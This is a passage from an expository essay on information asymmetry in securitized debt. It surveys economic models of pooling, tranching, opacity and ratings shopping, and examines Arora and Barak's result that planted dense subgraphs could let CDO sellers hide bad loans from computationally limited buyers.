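The result depends on the borrowers' risks being largely independent. DeMarzo proved that if the remaining risks all move together, pooling does not help the bank, however many loans it pools. A national fall in house prices is such a risk, so the mistake about correlation that distorted the ratings also weakens this argument for senior tranches. DeMarzo also assumes that buyers can do any calculation they need, an assumption that Arora, Barak and colleagues later questioned.

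A seller who knows less than some of the buyers has a different reason to pool his loans. Selling them together prevents expert buyers from picking out the best ones and leaving the rest to everyone else. DeMarzo therefore expects only uninformed sellers to offer pools without tranches.

DeMarzo thinks the seller's advantage often comes from private valuation models rather than from the loan files. He cites an auction that Bernardo and Cornell studied, in which the winning bid was on average more than 17% above the median bid.

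In DeMarzo's model, a bank that can choose from many tranches after valuing the loans sells the safest ones first, and sells fewer when the loans are good. Keeping a large junior stake therefore signals quality, which is the idea behind later laws requiring sellers to retain some of the risk. But buyers can trust the signal only if they can see the seller's whole position. Ashcraft and Schuermann note that credit derivatives let arrangers limit their exposure to the risky loans they had packaged. Magnetar's small investment in Squared did not signal quality, because its bet against the deal was far larger. Citigroup and UBS did roughly the reverse of what the model predicts by keeping the top tranches of their CDOs, which an informed seller should have been most willing to sell.

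### When it pays not to look

A buyer may also have a good reason not to investigate. *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (Dang, Gorton and Holmström, 2020) measures the value of investigating as the amount a buyer would save, on average, if he learned the security's payoff before paying. If the price *p* is no higher than the expected payoff, he would buy without investigating. Information then helps him only when the payoff *s* will be below the price, so its value is the average of *p* − *s* over all outcomes, counting it as zero when *s* is at least *p*.

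Suppose a bond has a 98% chance of paying $100 and a 2% chance of paying $50. Its fair price is $99. Finding out which it will pay saves the buyer $49 in the bad case, or 98 cents on average. If the research costs $1.50, he is better off buying without it. Other buyers in his position won't do the research either, so nobody has to worry about trading with someone who knows more.

Dang and colleagues proved that debt gives buyers less reason to investigate than any other security with the same expected payoff and the same assets behind it. Suppose the assets are equally likely to pay $50 or $150. Debt that promises $50 always pays in full, so a buyer gains nothing by investigating. A half share of the same assets pays $25 or $75 and has a fair price of $50. Knowing the payoff in advance is worth $12.50 to a buyer, who would avoid a $25 loss half the time. Debt reduces the value of investigating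 because its holder receives everything the assets pay until the debt is repaid. Buyers have even less reason to investigate when the assets are themselves debt, as when an investor borrows against a mortgage bond.

Dang and colleagues write that, in this theory, making a security more complicated would improve trade because the security would be more expensive to investigate.

Bad news can give the buyer a reason to investigate. If the chance of the $50 payoff rises from 2% to 10%, the bond is worth $95, and the information is worth $4.50 to a buyer paying that price, three times what it costs. A seller who cannot do the research himself then has to worry that the buyer will do it and take the bond only if it is good. He can avoid this by asking for $65 or less, because investigating would then save the buyer at most $1.50, which is no more than it costs. The seller therefore raises $65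 by borrowing against a bond worth $95.

In Dang and colleagues' own example, a bank needs to raise 0.3 units of cash against a debt it holds as collateral.

| News about the project behind the debt | Value of the collateral | Amount the bank raises |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.00 | 0.300 |
| Bad | 0.68 | 0.244 |
| Very bad | 0.40 | 0.040 |

After very bad news, the collateral has lost 60% of its value but is still worth more than the bank needs. Even so, the bank raises 87% less than before. The buyer does not investigate in any of the three cases, but the possibility that he might is enough to reduce the trade. If the bank needs the cash badly enough, it may ask for the full 0.3 and let him investigate. In the very bad case, he then refuses more than a third of the time.

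This explains well why lenders suddenly stopped accepting mortgage bonds as collateral in 2007 and 2008. It is less convincing as a reason not to check the bonds when an arranger first sells them. Ignorance helps trade only if both sides share it, and an arranger that had waived thousands of failing grades knew more than its buyers did. The project in the model also has the same prospects whether or not anyone investigates it, while a mortgage lender who expects no checks can make worse loans.

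Brunnermeier and Oehmke (2008) point out in *Complexity in Financial Markets* that when a security is so complex that nobody finds it worth investigating, bad news can build up unseen and cause a sudden fall in prices when it comes out.

### How opacity or complexity can serve the seller

In *Securitization, Transparency, and Liquidity*, Pagano and Volpin (2012) explain why an issuer with nothing to hide might still publish less than it could. In their model, an issuer's loans differ in whether they lose more in a mild slowdown or in a deep recession. Losses in a deep recession hurt investors more, but only sophisticated investors can work out how much those losses should lower the price. If the issuer publishes the details, those investors buy the underpriced deals and leave the overpriced ones to everyone else. Ordinary investors expect this, so they pay less for all the deals.

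Suppose this lowers the price of a $100 bond by $2. If the issuer publishes only a summary, nobody has an advantage at the first sale. Sophisticated investors may find the details later and trade on them, but that hurts only holders who have to sell early. A buyer who thinks there is a 30% chance that he will have to sell early and lose $2 takes only 60 cents off the price. In the model, the issuer always prefers the summary.

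The issuer's calculation leaves out harm to other people. Holders who cannot resell their bonds may have to sell other assets cheaply, which spreads the losses. Pagano and Volpin would therefore require detailed disclosure for risky securities, but not for safe ones, where it would make the first sale harder and bring little benefit. They note that mortgage bonds with a public guarantee remained easy to trade in 2008 and 2009, although many sellers named only a few basic features of the bonds they would deliver. The market for mortgage bonds without a guarantee froze.

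Complexity may also distort the ratings that ordinary buyers use instead of studying the details. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp consider an issuer who can collect several ratings and publish only the best. Suppose each agency is independently and equally likely to rate an asset one notch too high or too low. Each agency is right on average, but the better of two ratings is too high three-quarters of the time, and its average error is half a notch upward. With three agencies the average error rises to three-quarters of a notch, so more competition increases the bias. Issuers gain nothing by shopping for ratings on a simple asset, because the agencies agree.

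This could explain the timing of the problem. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but Skreta and Veldkamp argue that shopping for ratings became worthwhile only when assets grew complex enough for the agencies to disagree. If investors paid for ratings instead, the bias would shrink, but they might not buy enough ratings to keep the agencies in business. The argument also depends on some investors being naive, because buyers who understood that the issuer was shopping for ratings would discount the published one.

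A seller can also use complexity to charge more. Brunnermeier and Oehmke cite Bruce Carlin's *Strategic Retail Complexity in Financial Markets* (2009) for the idea that customers' ignorance gives sellers market power. When two banks offer the same product and customers can compare them, the banks have to undercut each other until the profit is small. But neither bank gains much by cutting its price if the terms are too confusing to compare. This argument fits products sold to households better than CDOs, whose buyers were mostly institutions, though many of them also relied on someone else's judgment.

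Sellers' choices may even reduce the number of investors who can evaluate structured products. An investor has to hire analysts and buy software before he knows which deals will come to market, and he must earn back the cost by trading on what he learns. Pagano and Volpin calculate that more investors will pay for this when defaults are more likely and informed traders earn more. During a boom, when the market is full of apparently safe tranches, informed traders can earn little. Few investors are then able to evaluate the tranches when defaults rise, and no single issuer has much reason to worry about that in advance.

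### Why more disclosure may not be enough

Complexity matters because investors need time to process information and can keep track of only so much, so access to the facts is not enough. Brunnermeier and Oehmke argue that extra documents can make an investor's decision worse by making the important information harder to find. Disclosure can also give an advantage to investors who are better at processing it, a problem Pagano and Volpin describe in the first sale of a security.

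One suggestion is that some securities come with a standard one-page summary of their main features and risks. Such a page would help only if it contained the right facts. The brief term sheet for Abacus, for example, left out Paulson's role.

A rule that targeted complex securities would also need a definition of complexity, and Brunnermeier and Oehmke could not find one that worked. Two natural measures are the number of layers between a security and the underlying loans, and the length of a full description of its payments. By either measure, a share in Goldman Sachs may be more complex than a CDO tranche, because Goldman owns CDOs along with many other things. Investors find the share easier to evaluate because they start from a market price that already reflects what other people know, rather than valuing it from the bottom up.

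Some investors in mortgage products used the ABX, an index of subprime bond prices, as a similar shortcut. When trading in the index mostly stopped, they had to go back to examining the individual loans. The securities became much harder to value even though their contracts had not changed, so a definition of complexity based only on the contract would not capture the difference.

### How evidence could tell the accounts apart

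Several of these accounts can explain why buyers did little checking and why trade later collapsed. They differ more in their other predictions.

| Account | What sets its predictions apart |
|---|---|
| DeMarzo | Informed sellers keep larger junior stakes in better pools |
| Dang and colleagues | Trade shrinks after bad public news even if nobody has investigated |
| Pagano and Volpin | Issuers withhold detail, but ratings are not too high on average |
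| Skreta and Veldkamp | Published ratings are too high, especially for complex assets, though each agency's ratings are right on average |
| Carlin | Sellers earn more on a confusing product than on a simple one of equal value |
| Too few skilled investors | Spending on analysis falls in a boom, leaving few informed buyers in the bust |

In short-term lending, loan size and collateral are more revealing than interest rates. In *The Information View of Financial Crises* (2020), Dang, Gorton and Holmström expect lenders to respond to bad news by lending less or asking for more collateral, whereas lenders who simply feared default could charge more interest.

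Ratings can be used to test two of the other accounts. If issuers had merely withheld detail, AAA bonds as a group should have been about as safe as their rating implied. Griffin and Tang found that most AAA notes met only the agency's AA standard, which counts against that account. The finding does not fit ratings shopping neatly either, because shopping can inflate ratings without any agency bending its own standards, and Griffin and Tang found the leniency inside a single agency.

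## Testing whether the seller has tampered with the pools

DeMarzo's argument for tranching applies to a bank that puts all its loans into one pool. A large bank fills many pools and can choose which ones get the bad loans. Arora, Barak and colleagues study that choice in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, the paper that describes the imaginary security with a 10,000-digit number. The buyer in its model knows the true chance of default and can see the contents of every pool the bank has sold, advantages that nobody had in 2006. The paper argues that he may still be unable to tell whether the bank has arranged the pools against him.

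### The model

A seller holds loans in *N* asset classes. One class might be loans to New Jersey borrowers with credit scores in a certain range. Each class contains *C* assets. Most classes are good, meaning that each of their assets has an even chance of defaulting, independently of the others. That default rate is far too high for mortgages, but it keeps the arithmetic simple, and the results also hold for many other rates. The remaining classes are lemons, whose assets all default. The buyer knows only that the number of lemons is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 2*n*. The seller knows which classes are lemons.

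The seller divides the assets among *M* pools of *D* assets each, with at most one asset from any class in each pool. He issues a security on each pool that pays a fixed amount if defaults stay within a limit and nothing otherwise. The paper calls this a binary CDO. When a binary CDO fails, the seller keeps whatever the surviving assets bring in, so he profits from failures.

The argument works only if the seller has many pools. In a reply to *Helping Wall Street Cheat With Theory* (2009), a blog post by the computer scientist Richard Lipton, Arora explained that a buyer offered a single CDO would assume it contained the seller's lemons. Lipton compares the seller of many CDOs to a card dealer who lets the player look through the whole deck but still controls which cards the player gets.

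### Why a few bad assets are enough

Suppose a pool has 100 assets and its security pays nothing if more than 65 default. A pool the seller hasn't tampered with has 50 defaults on average, with a standard deviation of five. The limit of 65 is three standard deviations above that average, so defaults exceed it only about 0.1% of the time.

Suppose the seller has put 30 lemons in the pool. All 30 default, and the other 70 assets add 35 defaults on average, so the expected total is 65. The security now fails about 45% of the time. The slides *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, by Arora, Barak and colleagues, use the same proportions.

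Thirty lemons is a large share of a pool of 100, but larger pools need proportionally fewer. The number needed is 3√*D*, where *D* is the pool's size, because the standard deviation grows only with the square root of *D*.

| Assets in the pool | Expected defaults | Limit | Lemons needed for roughly even odds of failure | Lemons as a share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 65 | 30 | 30% |
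| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,150 | 300 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 501,500 | 3,000 | 0.3% |

An early version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* compares this to swinging an election. If a million voters decided by tossing coins, a group of 1,000 who agreed to vote the same way would win about 84% of the time.

The seller does the most damage by concentrating his lemons. Suppose he has 1,000 classes of 100 assets each, 40 of the classes are lemons, and he fills 1,000 pools of 100 assets. If he fills the pools at random, each gets about four lemons, and about three of the 1,000 securities fail. If he uses the same assets but puts 30 lemons into each of 133 pools and almost none into the rest, about 61 securities fail.

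### Drawing the pools as a network

The buyer can draw a network of what he sees, with a dot for each pool along the top and a dot for each asset class along the bottom. He draws a line between a pool and a class if the pool contains an asset from that class. The example has 100,000 lines.

If the seller filled the pools at random, the lines are random too. If he tampered with them, 133 of the top dots and 40 of the bottom dots have 3,990 lines between them, compared with about 530 expected by chance. Computer scientists call an unusually well-connected group a dense subgraph, and they call it planted when someone has hidden it in an otherwise random network. The planted dense subgraph problem is to distinguish a network with a planted group from a purely random one. The paper calls the planted group a booby trap.

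The buyer doesn't need to know which classes are lemons to recognize tampering. The chance that a randomly filled pool contains at least 30 of 40 given classes is less than one in a billion trillion, so 133 such pools could not plausibly arise by accident. In principle, he could check every possible set of 40 classes to see whether an unusual number of pools draw heavily on it. But there are about 6 × 10⁷¹ such sets, and a computer that had checked a trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked only about 4 × 10²⁹.

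### What a real buyer can test

Computer scientists classify methods as feasible or infeasible by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. If that power is the cube, a problem of size 100 takes a million steps, and one of size 200 takes eight million. Exhaustive searches usually take exponential time, where the number of steps might, for example, double each time the size grows by one. At that rate, a problem of size 100 takes about 10³⁰ steps, and one of size 200 takes about 10⁶⁰.

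The real-life buyer in the paper can use any polynomial-time method. Whether such a method can detect tampering can be framed as a guessing game, which the blog post *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* (2009) presents as a short computer program. The program produces either a random network or one with a planted group, and the player sees the network and has to say which kind it is. By default, there are 1,000 pools of 500 assets, and a planted group has 25 pools and 25 classes. A blind guess is right half the time. The two kinds of network are computationally indistinguishable if no polynomial-time method does noticeably better than that once the networks are large.

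A buyer can find some traps easily by comparing the pools in pairs. This test is better than counting how many pools each class appears in, which the seller can defeat by using every class equally often. In the example with 1,000 pools, two randomly filled pools have about ten classes in common, give or take three, while two of the rigged pools have about 28 in common. A buyer with an ordinary computer would catch this seller at once.

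The same test is much weaker in a bigger market. Suppose there are a million classes, 5,000 of them lemons, and each pool has 10,000 assets. Two honest pools share about 100 classes, give or take ten. Two rigged pools with 300 lemons each share about 113, but many honest pairs share more than that.

The buyer can still add up small discrepancies across the whole network. One way is to count the loops in which two pools both contain the same two classes, since a planted group creates extra loops. Another is to use semidefinite programming to calculate an upper limit on how dense any group in the network can be. The seller therefore has to keep the planted group small. If the bigger market has 100,000 pools, a planted group of several thousand would show up in the loop count, but one of a few dozen would be indistinguishable from random variation. A few dozen rigged pools would do little harm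 among 100,000, so the large costs that the paper derives for binary CDOs apply to much larger markets.

The paper surveys these methods, along with a more advanced one that was then new, and finds a range of sizes in which none of them works. Its results assume that no other polynomial-time method works there either. Researchers had already proposed using the difficulty of this kind of problem to encrypt messages. A closely related problem, in which the hidden group is a clique (all its members are connected to one another), shows the same gap between what is possible in principle and what is feasible. According to *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (2025), an exhaustive search of a network of *n* dots can detect a clique of more than 2 log₂ *n* members, but all known polynomial-time tests fail if the clique is much smaller than √*n*. In a network of a million dots, those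 two sizes are about 40 and 1,000.

Buyers and rating agencies were not running even the feasible tests, according to Barak's comment on *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post on Princeton CITP's technology policy blog. He wrote that people in the industry just used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random defaults many times and averages the results, and that this would miss a planted group. A simulation that picks the lemon classes at random on each run will almost never pick the ones the seller has clustered together, so the rigged pools look as safe as the others. Arora added in his reply to Lipton that the market was too opaque for anyone to be sure how to construct the network.

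### What tampering costs the buyer

The paper measures the damage with what it calls the lemon cost. If *F* is the total amount that the securities pay, the lemon cost is

Δ = E[*F* with no lemons] − min E[*F* with 2*n* lemon classes]

E is the average over all possible loan outcomes. The minimum is over every choice of which classes are the lemons, so it describes the worst arrangement for the buyer. If each security in the example with 1,000 pools pays $1 million unless it fails, the lemon cost is roughly $2 million when the seller fills the pools at random and $60 million when he tampers with them.

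The cost of complexity is the extra lemon cost that a seller can impose without the buyer being able to detect it. Formally, it is the largest difference in average lemon cost between randomly filled pools and pools filled otherwise that the buyer cannot distinguish from random. If the buyer in the example could not tell the seller's pools from random ones, the cost of complexity would be at least $58 million.

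The next table gives the paper's results for several products. The formulas leave out constants, so they show how the costs grow in very large markets but not the dollar figure for any particular market.

| What the seller offers | Lemon cost with randomly filled pools | Lemon cost with a planted group |
|---|---|---|
| The assets themselves | *n* | *n* |
| Binary CDOs | *nN*/(*M*√*D*), much less than *n* | *n*√(*N*/*M*), much more than *n* |
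| Tranched CDOs | *nN*/(*MD*) | *n*√(*N*/(*MD*)) |
| Binary CDO-squared | Close to 0 | *N*/4, the entire payout |
| Tranched CDO-squared | Close to 0 | *n*√(*N*/(*MD*)) |

A buyer with unlimited computing power can insist on pools without a planted group, so he faces only the costs in the middle column, and DeMarzo's argument for tranching still holds for him. A real buyer can't rule out the costs in the last column, and with binary CDOs he may be worse off than if he had bought the assets directly.

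Tampering can cost the buyer more than the lemons are worth because when a binary CDO fails, he also loses the payments from the good assets. In a pool of 10,000 assets with 300 lemons and a limit of 5,150 defaults, about 150 of the lemons would have paid if they had been normal assets, so the lemons remove only about 150 payments from the pool. But the buyer, who expected the equivalent of 4,850 payments, gets nothing about half the time. He loses about 2,400 payments on average, 16 times as many as the lemons remove.

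The tranched CDO is closer to what banks sold. The seller keeps the junior tranche, and the buyer bears only the losses from defaults above the limit. In the same pool, those losses would average about 20 payments. Each bad asset costs the buyer at most one payment, so the lemon cost stays below *n* even with tampering.

Tampering still raises the lemon cost of the tranched CDO. Each class has *MD*/*N* assets. If that number is 100, the lemon cost is about *n*/100 for honest pools and *n*/10 for rigged ones. The seller's junior stake does not prevent this, although many people in the market expected it to.

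The binary CDO produces the most striking results but is the less realistic product. The paper's defense is that a tranche can drop sharply in price as soon as it starts to lose money, because of a downgrade or a lawsuit. That fairly describes the position of an investor who has to sell after a downgrade, but an investor who can hold the tranche to the end loses only the shortfall.

Tampering costs the buyer most with a CDO-squared, because its default limit can fall between the number of failures expected from honest pools and the number expected from rigged ones. In the example with 1,000 pools, about three securities fail if the pools are honest and about 61 if they are rigged. A binary CDO-squared that held all 1,000 securities and paid nothing if more than 32 failed would almost always pay if the pools were honest and almost never if they were rigged. The buyer would then lose everything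 because of tampering he could not detect. With tranching, the second layer still removes nearly all the risk from honest pools and leaves most of it in rigged ones, but it does not multiply the loss in this way.

Brunnermeier and Oehmke had looked for a workable measure of a security's complexity, and the cost of complexity partly provides one. By this measure, a binary CDO-squared is more complex than a binary CDO, which is more complex than a tranched CDO. Counting the layers between the security and the loans would not distinguish the binary CDO from the tranched one.

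### What the seller loses

Buyers who know they can't detect tampering will expect it and pay less, so the cost falls on sellers, including honest ones. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with the paper in a computing journal, describes two possibilities: buyers are fooled and sellers make excess profits, or buyers learn not to trust sellers.

The paper returns to DeMarzo's model to estimate the second kind of loss. In this model, a dollar that arrives later is worth only 90 cents to the seller. Each good class is now worth $1 on average. Buyers know that up to 20% of the classes may be lemons, and the seller knows that 10% of his are. His assets are worth 0.9*N*, so he would gain a tenth of that, or 9% of *N*, if he could sell everything at its true value. DeMarzo's formula gives the share he sells, and the last column of the table shows how much of the potential gain he loses.

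| What he sells, and to whom | Lowest value buyers think possible | Actual value | Share he sells | Loss, as a percentage of *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assets themselves | 0.80*N* | 0.90*N* | 31% | 6.23% |
| The senior tranche of one CDO | 0.80*N* | 0.80*N* | 100% | 1% |
| Many binary CDOs, to buyers with unlimited computing power | 0.75*N* | 0.76*N* | 88% | 2.34% |
| Many binary CDOs, to real buyers | 0.60*N* | 0.80*N* | 6% | 8.54% |

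With real buyers, the seller does worse than if he had never created the securities. Buyers have to allow for a large trap, so he can convince them that his pools are sound only by keeping 94% of them. He then raises hardly any cash, though raising cash was his reason for selling.

The 8.54% depends heavily on the range of values that buyers consider possible, which the paper assumes for its example. If the lowest value were 0.7*N* instead of 0.6*N*, the loss would be 6.9%, which is still worse than selling the assets directly. At 0.75*N* it would be 4.8%, and the CDOs would be worth creating. The conclusion therefore holds only if buyers have reason to fear a fairly large trap.

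The calculation also assumes that the seller keeps the same share of every CDO. A seller might do better by keeping more of some CDOs than of others to show which are good. The paper tests two such strategies and finds that neither helps, but it doesn't prove that no such strategy would.

Reputation might also protect buyers, since a bank that wants to sell CDOs again next year has a reason not to cheat. Arora and colleagues accept that this could solve the problem, but in their slides they respond by quoting Alan Greenspan, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who admitted in 2008 that he had been wrong to expect self-interest to lead banks to protect their own shareholders.

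### Why an honest seller cannot prove his innocence

Anyone who finds a trap can easily prove it exists by listing the pools and classes involved, so that others can count the lines between them. An honest seller has to prove that the network contains no such group, and he has no comparable evidence to show. He could publish his whole procedure for filling the pools, but buyers would have to take his word that he had followed it.

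Computer scientists believe there is no general way to write a short, easily checked proof that a network has no dense subgraph. This belief is related to the conjecture NP ≠ coNP, which holds that for some yes-or-no questions, a "yes" always has a short proof but a "no" sometimes does not. Akerlof's car dealer can offer a warranty or show the repair records, but the seller of these CDOs has no equivalent unless he builds them in a special way from the start. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) shows that such a construction is possible.

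A contract could replace a proof with a large fine, owed if anyone ever found a planted group in the seller's pools, but this could punish honest sellers. Sellers fill pools under many other constraints, so a dense group could arise without the seller knowing, and a buyer who found it could collect the fine. Setting the fine equal to the security's price would not solve this, because the buyer could keep quiet about the group, see how the loans performed, and cancel the deal only if they did badly.

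### Looking for the trap after the losses

A penalty would also require someone to find the group, which should be easier once the buyer knows which loans have defaulted. In the simplest version of the model, every asset in a lemon class defaults, while the chance that all 100 assets in a good class default is one in 2¹⁰⁰. The buyer can therefore easily identify the lemon classes, count how many are in each pool, and find the group.

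Lemons are harder to identify if default rates vary among the good classes. In one of the paper's examples, a good class can have a default rate anywhere from 20% to 80%, and a lemon class anywhere from 50% to 80%. Lemons average 65% and good classes 50%, so the seller still gains by concentrating the lemons. But half of the good classes also have rates between 50% and 80%. With 960 good classes and 40 lemons, about 520 classes have rates in that range, and only 40 of them are lemons.

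If the limit on defaults is so high that honest pools almost never fail, nearly every security that fails will belong to the trap, and the buyer can find the group by listing the failures. A trap can stay hidden after the defaults occur only if enough honest pools also fail.

The paper acknowledges that its main assumption is not enough to prove that the trap stays hidden in these cases, but it proves a similar result for a slightly different kind of random network. In that network, finding the group after the losses is about as hard as finding it beforehand in a network with half as many classes. The buyer could tell from simple counts that someone had planted a group, but not where. Princeton CITP said that a buyer who had lost money could not prove tampering, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes.

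One reader of *Helping Wall Street Cheat With Theory* asked whether all the buyers could prove the fraud by combining their results. They could at least show that something was wrong. In the example with 1,000 pools, they would find 61 failures where they expected about three, too many to be bad luck. The seller would have to argue that the classes were not independent. Buyers in the model would know this was false, but buyers in 2008 could not be sure, because house prices had fallen across the whole country.

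## How far the intractability result can be trusted

Arora and colleagues assume that a buyer cannot find a planted group quickly, which nobody has proved. They make the assumption in almost the strongest form that the algorithms of the time allowed, and they accept that better algorithms would lower the costs they calculated. Even if the assumption is true, it helps a dishonest seller only if real markets are large enough and real products fragile enough for the argument to apply.

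### Typical cases and worst cases

When the paper appeared in 2009, the operations researcher Mike Trick objected that computers often solve NP-hard problems. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also solve every problem whose answers are easy to check. NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and most cases may be easy. *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* replied that the paper instead assumes the problem is hard on average for networks drawn at random in a specified way. The seller needs this kind of hardness because he has to hide the group in the pools he actually sells.

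The best algorithm that Arora and colleagues knew of came from *Detecting High Log-Densities* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2010). It counts small tree-shaped patterns and can detect a planted group whose log-density is higher than that of the whole network. Log-density is the logarithm of the average number of lines per dot divided by the logarithm of the number of dots.

A network of a million dots with about 1,000 lines per dot has a log-density of 0.5. A hidden group of 1,000 dots has a higher log-density if each member has more than about 32 lines to other members, compared with about one by chance. A group could therefore be up to about 30 times as dense as expected and the algorithm could still miss it. Bhaskara and colleagues singled out this case as the barrier to further progress. They also gave an algorithm that finds somewhat sparser groups, but it takes more than polynomial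 time, though far less than a full search.

The planted dense subgraph problem still seems to be intractable. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (Li, 2026) lists it among problems with a range of cases that exhaustive search can solve but no known polynomial-time method can. However, Li studies ordinary networks, whereas the buyer's network has pools on one side and asset classes on the other.

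### Evidence that the problem is hard

Nobody can yet prove that every fast method fails, so researchers prove that whole families of methods do. One family consists of low-degree polynomials, which combine a few entries at a time from a table that has a 1 where a line joins a pool to a class and a 0 elsewhere. For example, a polynomial of degree four can count the loops in which two pools share the same two classes. Another family, called sum-of-squares, is a series of increasingly large semidefinite programs.

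Most of this work is about the planted clique problem, in which every member of the hidden group is connected to every other. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) reports that both families of algorithms fail for cliques much smaller than √*n*, although the sum-of-squares proofs don't cover a narrow range of sizes just below √*n*.

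Their own algorithms, published in September 2026, work faster on cliques of around √*n* members and, given more time, can find cliques that are a fixed fraction of that size. In a network of a million dots, where √*n* is 1,000, finding a clique of 332 would take about 10¹⁴ steps, ignoring constant factors, and finding one of 107 would take about 2 × 10²². At a trillion steps a second, the first search takes a few minutes and the second more than 600 years. Both methods run in polynomial time, so that label is only a rough guide to what a buyer could compute in practice.

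Two months later, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, still knew of no polynomial-time method for cliques much smaller than √*n*. They also discuss a 2010 encryption scheme that assumes a hidden group in a two-sided network is hard to detect, which is the problem closest to the buyer's. Other researchers have proved that low-degree polynomials cannot break that assumption, but nobody has derived it from the planted clique conjecture. The scheme also used smaller planted groups than the finance paper does, so this is only evidence about a similar problem.

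According to a 2018 conjecture, if polynomials up to a certain degree fail, so does every algorithm with a corresponding running time that can tolerate some noise in the data. This would have made the low-degree results much more powerful, but researchers found counterexamples in 2025. Li still considers low-degree tests valuable for predicting which problems are hard, though their failure is no longer strong evidence that every other method would fail.

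### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A more famous assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted in October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* yes-or-no variables can satisfy a whole list of conditions, each involving three of them. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the worst cases grows exponentially with *n*. An OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, according to Aaronson (2026), grows roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. Both refutations have machine-checked proofs.

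The saving is small. With a million variables, √log *n* is about 3.7, and with a trillion it is about 5.3. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory.

The refutation removes the support for a theoretical result by Pasin Manurangsi, who used the hypothesis to show that no polynomial-time method can come close to finding the densest subgraph in every network. A version of the result that assumes only that no 3-SAT algorithm is much faster than exp(*n*/√log *n*) may survive, because that running time is still nearly exponential. An older result by Subhash Khot also assumes less, but it rules out only approximations arbitrarily close to the true maximum.

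These results are all about worst cases, and the finance paper does not depend on them. A buyer could translate the search for a planted group into a 3-SAT problem, but the new algorithms would still need far more than polynomial time to solve it. The refutation is still a reason for some caution. Many experts trusted the Exponential Time Hypothesis partly because years of attempts to disprove it had failed, and the case for the planted-group assumption also rests partly on failed attempts to disprove it.

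### Does the result need all-or-nothing payoffs?

According to the paper's abstract, derivatives can increase the cost of asymmetric information instead of reducing it. This holds for binary CDOs, which pay nothing once defaults pass a set limit. But with the tranched CDOs that banks mostly sold, this "lemon cost" is always lower than if the seller sold the assets directly, even when the seller tampers with the pools.

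The claim that securitization makes the problem worse depends on how closely a real tranche resembles a binary one, which pays either in full or not at all. The resemblance is closest for an investor who must sell after a downgrade, and for the very thin tranches that tended to lose either nothing or everything.

### How large the market would have to be

The paper's theorems describe what happens as the number of asset classes *N* grows without limit. The paper acknowledges that this is at odds with economic practice, but says that most of the effects are already significant "at magnitude of thousands". Its CDO-squared example does not support this claim.

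The example has *M* = *N*^0.8 pools of *D* = *N*^0.3 assets each. The seller puts *d* = 6√*D* lemons into each of *m* = *N*^0.7 rigged pools. A pool can't hold more lemons than assets, so 6√*D* can't exceed *D*, and *D* must be at least 36. Since *D* = *N*^0.3, *N* must be at least 36^(10/3), or about 154,000, and at that minimum every asset in a rigged pool is a lemon.

The seller also needs enough lemons for the rigged pools, which require 6*N*^0.85. He has up to 2*N*^0.8 lemon classes with *N*^0.1 assets in each, or up to 2*N*^0.9 lemons. This is enough only if *N*^0.05 is at least 3, so *N* must be at least 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

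| Quantity | When the lemons first fit in a pool | When the seller first has enough lemons |
|---|---|---|
| Asset classes | 154,000 | 3.5 billion |
| Pools | 14,000 | 43 million |
| Assets in each pool | 36 | 729 |
| Lemons in each rigged pool | 36 | 162 |
| Lemons needed | 154,000 | 775 million |
| Lemons available | 93,000 | 775 million |

Cordell and colleagues found 727 CDOs of asset-backed bonds across all issuers. The larger market in the table would need 31 billion assets, while about 26 million loans backed the whole private mortgage market.

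Even there, the buyer would catch the seller by counting loops. To hide a group from that count, the paper requires, among other conditions, that (*md*²/*n*)² be much smaller than *MD*²/*N*. In the example *n* is *N*^0.8, so the first quantity is 1,296 × *N*^0.4 and the second is *N*^0.4. The first is 1,296 times the second at every size, so the example always breaks the condition. With 3.5 billion classes, honest pools would produce about 10.8 million loops, give or take 3,300, and tampering would add about 440,000.

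A smaller group would be harder to detect, but the paper's other conditions keep *m* above *N*^0.65, and even at that size the seller would need more than 10²² classes to avoid detection by the loop count. The paper's most dramatic result, in which the buyer of a binary CDO-squared loses everything, therefore has no worked example at a realistic size. This does not refute the general theorem, and different parameters might work in smaller markets.

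Small problems can still be too hard for a buyer. The paper points out that banks might find semidefinite programming impractical even though it runs in polynomial time. *The computational hardness of pricing compound options* (Braverman and Pasricha, 2014), about options on other options, estimates that some small cases need about 10¹⁸ or 10²⁴ queries. At a trillion queries per second, these would take about 12 days and 32,000 years, so a firm with more computing power could have an advantage in pricing. But compound options are different contracts, and their difficulty doesn't come from planted groups.

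The model also assumes that different asset classes default independently. The paper argues that its results still hold if all the classes share some risk, because investors can easily hedge that risk with an industry price index. Such hedging was hard in the crisis, when trading in the ABX index of subprime bonds mostly stopped. A fall in house prices could also make honest and rigged pools fail together, in which case tampering would explain much less of the failure.

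### Whether anyone has found a planted group

Early coverage overstated the result's immediate practical relevance. Boing Boing (2009) wrote that buyers "literally can't tell" whether someone has tampered with a CDO, using the example of a seller who builds 1,000 CDOs from 1,000 asset classes. But comparing the pools in pairs can reveal tampering by a seller of that size.

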